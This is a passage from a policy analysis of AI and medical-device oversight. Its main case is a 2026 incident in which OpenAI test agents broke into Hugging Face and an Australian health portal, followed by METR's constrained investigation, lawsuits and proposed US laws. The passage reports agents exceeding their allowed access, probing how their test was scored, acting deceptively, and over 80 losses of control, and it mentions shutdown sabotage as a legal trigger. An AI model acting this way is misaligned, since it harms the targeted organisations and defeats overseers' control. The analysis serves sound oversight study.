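The EU's main response to PIP was Regulation 2017/745, which took effect in May 2021. Every notified body had to reapply for authorisation, and experts from other EU countries and the European Commission joined the national authority in inspecting it. Notified bodies had to employ their own clinical experts. They also had to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of what the factory was making, so a company in PIP's position would have found it much harder to prepare for an inspection. For some of the riskiest implants, an independent panel would review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

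Many notified bodies did not meet the new requirements in time or decided not to apply. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012, but only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect. The regulation also gave them far more work, because they had to reassess devices already on sale and because it moved many products, including much medical software, into classes that need an outside assessment. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates.

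Devices that doctors relied on were going to lose their certificates because the notified bodies that examine them lacked capacity. In 2023 the EU moved the transition deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage* explains that the extension was meant to keep devices available to patients. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that the EU had to extend the transition periods several times because of bottlenecks at the notified bodies.

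Some devices can therefore stay on sale under certificates from the old system, which missed the PIP fraud, until almost 19 years after that fraud came to light. A maker can keep such a certificate only if it doesn't significantly change the device's design, which discourages improvements as well as risky alterations. The stricter rules have probably made assessments better, though nobody has repeated Hwang and colleagues' comparison for devices approved under them. But patients don't benefit from a stricter assessment of a device until it has been carried out.

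The number of notified bodies has since recovered to roughly 55, judging by the Italian health ministry's estimate that Italy's 11 or so make up nearly a fifth of the total. But Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, still attributed the backlogs to a shortage of notified bodies. She works for a company that helps health-service staff develop new products, so she sees the delays from the applicant's side. Companies also complain of high costs and of rules that countries interpret differently, and more assessors alone would not fix those problems.

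### The 2025 proposal

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the regulation, changes it expects to save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would instead review each device at intervals that depend on its risk. Some software would move down to class I, where its maker could certify it without a notified body.

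AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* reports that, under the proposal, routine audits would take place every two years unless there were signs of trouble. Notified bodies would make surprise visits only when safety data justified them or a public authority asked. This would save a good deal of work at honest companies, but it would partly bring back the rule that the Court of Justice described in the PIP case, under which the examiner looks harder only after something has aroused suspicion. In PIP's case, ruptured implants did so. The proposal would partly compensate by letting authorities call for extra scrutiny of any device that seriously concerns them, a power that now covers only certain high-risk devices.

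EU countries also disagree about who should supervise the notified bodies. An Italian health ministry official, Alessandra Basilisco, told AboutPharma's *Revisione Mdr-Ivdr* that Italy wants its own authorities to keep leading the inspections of Italian notified bodies, nearly all of which are private. She also called these bodies a sector the ministry wants to protect. A supervisor that wants its country's certification business to prosper has its own conflict of interest, although national officials may know these firms best.

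The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee backed an amended version on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, and the full Parliament was due to vote later that month (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). Negotiations with national governments would follow. The committee wants notified bodies to reuse earlier audits, including those from other countries, and wants to stop requiring a complete reassessment for some product updates. The Commission has already used its existing powers to make the process more predictable, through an implementing regulation of May 2026. MedTech Europe's industry newsletter, *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026), welcomed the regulation.

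Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU, but Mondaq's *Broad Changes To MHRA Proposed Under UK Health Bill* describes a proposed power that could let the state regulator license devices itself instead of leaving this to private bodies. Device makers would then no longer be clients of their examiners, though the regulator would have to find assessors with much the same skills as those at the private bodies.

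### Raising standards when examiners are scarce

The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems, but for frontier models they would be short of expertise rather than staff time. Device assessors have thousands of products to review, while there are so few frontier developers that even a small group of examiners with the right skills could review every major release. Stein and colleagues argue that a regulator needs help from private auditors mainly when the volume of audits is high, which suggests that a well-staffed public body could do much of the frontier work itself. However, a strict licensing test would disqualify some of the few people who can do this work.

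A government could avoid part of Europe's trouble by licensing auditors before it makes their approval compulsory, and by requiring approval at first only for the few most capable models. Its own staff could examine those models while the private auditors build up their teams. If it sets a date and hopes that enough auditors will qualify, it may have to choose between delaying safe models and letting all models through unexamined. Developers waiting for approval would press it to let the models through, and could reasonably complain that the delay was not their fault.

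## Who investigated the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that operate software to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents. No public body had the job of finding out why, whereas official investigators do this after an air crash. OpenAI investigated itself and invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine part of what happened. State attorneys general then began demanding documents, and California sued in November.

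### Who knew what, and when

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs the first weeks, mostly from OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The agents prepare and carry out the attack, and OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
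| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account, and OpenAI agrees terms with METR and Redwood |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff give more details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general announces a subpoena, a legal demand for information |
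| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood publish one of 91 pages |
| End of September | California's attorney general serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI, which had caused it. OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's and left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

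### The terms of METR's investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they are unusually open about the conditions they worked under.

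OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

The agreement left out much of what a regulator would ask first. METR was not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Yet Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, mentions that related behaviour began in training in May and that agents were still compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

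Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators good access. It handed over about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but it provided a much broader set after the investigators said these were incomplete. They tested the new set by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that it covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. Their report also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers, as many people had believed.

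OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign that this was false, but they could not search OpenAI's systems to check. They thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the main records before OpenAI copied them, but could not rule it out. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. So they could study what the model had done but not how it would have behaved under different conditions. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

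METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication either, so METR's report does not confirm OpenAI's account. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, but it chose those advisers too.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. METR could say whether anything important was missing, and it stated that nothing important was missing except where noted in the report. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts in the public version.

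A footnote in the report is more worrying. METR depends on good relationships with developers, and the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed developers to invite it again.

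### The free credits

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading and analysis.

Free usage is less of a temptation than a fee. METR can't pay salaries with it, and OpenAI presumably spent less than the list price to provide it. But METR needed it to do the work, and OpenAI controlled how much it got. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit for the model tenfold between their first and third visits. It also had to give them a version without certain safety filters, because those filters had been interfering with the analysis.

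GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, although Greenblatt's summary attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) observes that the tool, the subject and the funder all came from the same company. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained of "completely inadequate human time".

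If an independent fund had paid the bill, METR would have owed OpenAI less, but it would still have needed OpenAI to lift the limits and filters. METR probably could not have used a competitor's model instead, because OpenAI would not want its confidential transcripts on a competitor's computers. A public investigator could run an openly available model on its own machines, though the analysis might be weaker.

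Free credits appear to be a normal part of METR's work. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had used about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR. METR did not notice for a while, partly because its own usage is normally so high.

### What evaluators asked for

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

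METR was open about its investigation, publishing the terms, the value of the credits and even the pressure its investigators had felt. However, it did not have full editorial control, and no second outside team studied the same transcripts, so nobody could independently check how METR had read them. Access equal to that of OpenAI's own researchers would have let the investigators search OpenAI's systems directly, but not run the main model if those researchers really couldn't use it either.

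Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has written bills on AI auditing, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A rule on editorial control would not remove their fear of losing access. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

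### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is publicly funded and does not rely on developers for income. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. AISI does most of its work before models are released, whereas METR went into OpenAI after an incident.

AISI's tests in 2026 found that frontier models were quickly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task considerably more often than an earlier OpenAI model. AISI published that result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. AISI had tested Astra with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, so the result doesn't show that the released version was too dangerous. AISI had no power to stop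 the release, even if the filters had failed.

AISI can't insist on seeing a model either. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed its position in October after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access. Narayan said he was confident the tests would go ahead, but that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

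METR therefore has to stay on good terms with developers. AISI does too, and it also has to worry about the developers' government. Public funding frees AISI from the financial conflict of interest and lets it keep a permanent staff of testers without selling their services to the companies they test. Britain could give AISI a legal right of access but might struggle to enforce it against American companies, especially if the US government told them to refuse.

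### The Australian health portal

In June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) reports no sign that the agent accessed personal information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month.

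OpenAI apparently learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If those dates are right, there were two delays. OpenAI could shorten the first, before it discovered the access, by monitoring its agents better. The second, before it told the government, depended on how quickly the company chose to report what it knew. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to confirm what had happened, but the Australian government couldn't check its systems for damage until it knew about the intrusion.

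Other AI companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers have often disclosed them weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That is better than waiting for certainty, but OpenAI can change this policy, unlike a legal deadline such as the one California sets for some serious incidents. In October nearly 500 scientists called for an international body that would receive a report of every incident caused by a failure to contain a model, with the reports eventually made public.

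### What a subpoena can obtain

Public authorities began inquiries before METR had published anything. The subpoena announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) defines the incident to include any unauthorised access by OpenAI's models during July, so it covers the week after 13 July, which METR's terms excluded. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. At the end of that month an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed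 its part in the breach.

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he was also investigating other cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. On 16 November he filed the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

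An authority with compulsory powers can demand internal messages and meeting minutes, question employees under oath, and ask a judge to punish a company that refuses. The company can challenge a demand in court, but it can't set the questions or edit the findings. This matters most when managers' conduct is at issue. Infobae repeats a report by the Spanish news site elDiario.es that OpenAI employees had warned managers about the agents' dangerous behaviour before the attack, and that the company carried on to avoid delaying its commercial plans. Investigators can't tell whether that is true from transcripts of the agents' work, but they might be able to from emails and sworn testimony.

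These powers can be slow to produce anything, however. METR saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks of reaching its agreement. Almost seven weeks after serving its subpoena, California complained that OpenAI had sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. It did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, information that METR's terms did not cover. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

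Employees may also speak less freely to a prosecutor than they did to METR's researchers. Bonta is an elected politician who wants to win his case, and OpenAI's lawyers have reason to limit what he learns. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. An invited investigator may get more help from staff, but only on questions the company is willing to answer.

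A lawsuit can force a company to change. California wants the court to order safer testing and take away any profits that OpenAI made through unlawful conduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the credits OpenAI gave METR. Courts can count violations in other ways that produce far larger sums. Still, the order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. To check that OpenAI was obeying the order, California's lawyers would need help from people with skills like those of METR's investigators.

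## The White House accord and federal oversight of AI

States have gone furthest in pursuing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. Presidents have relied instead on executive orders, which a successor can cancel, and on promises from the companies. The most recent promise is an accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, less than three months after the breach.

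### From the 2023 commitments to the June 2026 order

President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Later that year he ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump repealed that order hours after returning to office in January 2025. When his administration began asking in 2026 for early access to models, Senator Mark Warner welcomed the change but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

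The administration changed its mind mainly because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become so good at finding weaknesses in software. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. The order Trump signed privately on 2 June was much the same, except that it cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14.

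According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, several agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving access to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

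The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly. The order expressly rules out creating a mandatory licence or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI". Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, noted that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the order had mandatory implications, since it set up classified benchmarks and a review period that a later government could build on.

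### The Mythos directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, presumably because it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

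According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that other models on sale posed the same risk. It didn't think a narrow flaw justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government had acted after Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, raised concerns with the White House.

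Allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems lost access too. A week earlier, the president had insisted in a memorandum that no supplier should be able to cut off AI that American forces depend on. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the directive "baffling", given that the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

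The federal government can stop a model that is already on sale, but it has no regular procedure for deciding when to do so. Officials may have had good reason to worry about Fable 5, but Anthropic could not have prepared for a standard that nobody had published. The government also had no comparable process for models that no powerful executive had complained about. Binding rules would have limited the officials as well as the company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes most AI mandates but also objected to the directive, as a step towards political control of computing.

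### What the six companies signed

The accord is a single page, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

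1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
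4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is a reasonable design for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. The fourth layer is especially useful because it gives an auditor someone to report to above the managers whose work it criticises, which Boeing's designees lacked. But in the third layer, the auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended, so it could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish the results.

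Most of the six oversight tasks stay with the companies.

| Task | Who performs it under the accord | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Each company | None |
| Writing standards | The companies, at regular joint meetings | None, apart from the classified cyber threshold |
| Testing | The company's staff and its auditor | Some testing, if the developer agrees |
| Deciding on release | Each company | None as a rule, though Commerce withdrew two models in June |
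| Supervising the checkers | A committee of the company's board | None |
| Investigating and enforcing | The same committee | Only under other laws, such as consumer protection |

No federal body decides how much risk the public should bear, routinely approves releases, or checks that the auditors are competent. Some states have begun to fill these gaps, and California has passed a law on approving AI auditors.

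The federal role in enforcement also looks weaker than it did. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he left out the FTC, which is investigating several developers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Trump created this group on 4 October to keep America ahead in AI and to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities. Ferguson may still pursue the developers vigorously, but he answers to a president who prefers self-policing and who, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, can dismiss him at will.

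### The first deadlines

On 3 December administration officials met the companies and agreed on a timetable, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

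Both dates were still ahead in early December, so nobody could yet check whether the companies had met them. The first should be easy to check if the companies name their auditors. A board meeting is harder for an outsider to confirm, and the wording "will aim" lets the companies miss the date without breaking their commitment. None of the dates is for a completed audit. The auditors are also due to be in place a month before the minimum standards they might audit against, which is an odd order. That could work well if the auditors help find gaps in the standards, but they would later be judging rules they had helped write.

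### How long voluntary promises last

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety framework a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable for a company that thinks a less careful rival would overtake it, but companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the public most needed the pledge.

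In November Anthropic paused its releases, even though doing so somewhat harmed its own interests. On that occasion, at least, it behaved better than its written commitments required. Outsiders can't rely much on a developer's current pledges to predict what it will do next, since it may behave better or worse than it pledged.

Anthropic and OpenAI made a more specific promise in September 2026. On the 12th, in an essay calling for the industry to slow down, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators could solve some of the problems METR had during its six days at OpenAI's offices, because an examiner who is there all year can ask for missing records and notice when staff change a test. Their independence depends on who employs them and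 who can remove them. A utility can't remove the NRC inspectors stationed at its plant, whereas Boeing paid its designees and managed their careers. Unless a law protects embedded evaluators, a developer can end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable.

The accord may last longer than a promise by one company, because six companies made it together and each loses less by being careful if its rivals are careful too. The White House has also followed it up by setting dates. A company that publicly breaks its word might face a claim that it misled customers, like the one California has brought against OpenAI. But a company that quietly does the minimum faces no penalty. The signatories' plan to write standards together also carries antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to slow AI development. A statute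 could specify what the companies are allowed to agree on.

The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Amodei signed it while calling for mandatory testing. But Trump still opposes federal legislation.

### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its main duties would fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, and tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the federal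 testing centre, then still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would audit developers' compliance. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), these audits would take place twice a year.

Unlike the accord, the draft would create a public supervisor for the auditors and a legal duty to undergo audits. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's present budget, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The money may matter as much as the legal powers, because a licence means little if the agency that issues it can't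 judge the quality of an audit.

The draft ran to nearly 270 pages and covered topics from job losses to fraud. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and imposes greater duties on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports among these duties. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The threshold measures computing power, not danger, so it would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

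The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) deals with AI systems that have already gone wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down or conceals its actions from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require a company to disable one ability or limit access. The company would carry out the order itself, and inspectors could check that it had. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

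This procedure would be clearer than the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, are offered to outside users, and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before Lieu introduced the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it, because the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A new model could also fall outside the bill during its first months on sale, before it has earned enough, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use.

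Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that such proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The bill specifies some of this, but phrases such as "a goal its developer never intended" could cover a lot of ordinary misbehaviour.

### The dispute over state law

Both of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals prompted a dispute over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them be stricter but not more lenient. The June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws on the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act as introduced had a narrower ban on "new substantive obligations" for developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It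 did not affect laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for children.

The industry and the White House had already tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

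Federal pressure can influence state AI legislation even without a change in federal law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers later signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

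Trahan has since moved towards preserving stricter state laws. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum federal standards and let states go further. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, also opposes a federal limit on how strict state laws can be and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

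The November elections gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. That improves the chances of a floor, but Senate Democrats would still need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and both houses would need many more to override a veto by Trump. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act has become law, and both will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before it ends in early January. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. At the debate on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

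### The case for self-policing

Trump argued that outsiders can't easily examine such complicated systems. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after the signing. But Britain's AISI does this regularly, and the accord requires an outside auditor to do some of it. Complexity is a better argument against detailed rules that might be out of date within months than against any public examiner.

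The administration's broader reason is competition with China. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump attributed America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Sacks had called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to innovation in the country, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Delay does have drawbacks, as European patients' earlier access to new heart devices showed. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that the race encourages unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. He wants both regulation and legal liability. The companies also no longer all favor moving fast, since several of their leaders had called for a slower pace shortly before they signed the accord.

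Thierer's subtler objection, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), is that a legal standard can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies do only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. This can happen, but the nuclear utilities set themselves standards above the legal minimum through INPO. The accord's signatories could likewise promise more than a law required.

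Trade associations put more weight on having one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says conflicting state laws are especially costly for small businesses, some of which might leave a state rather than comply. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's assumption that pre-emption would speed up AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). No independent source has confirmed the estimate, and it covers state AI laws in general, many of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

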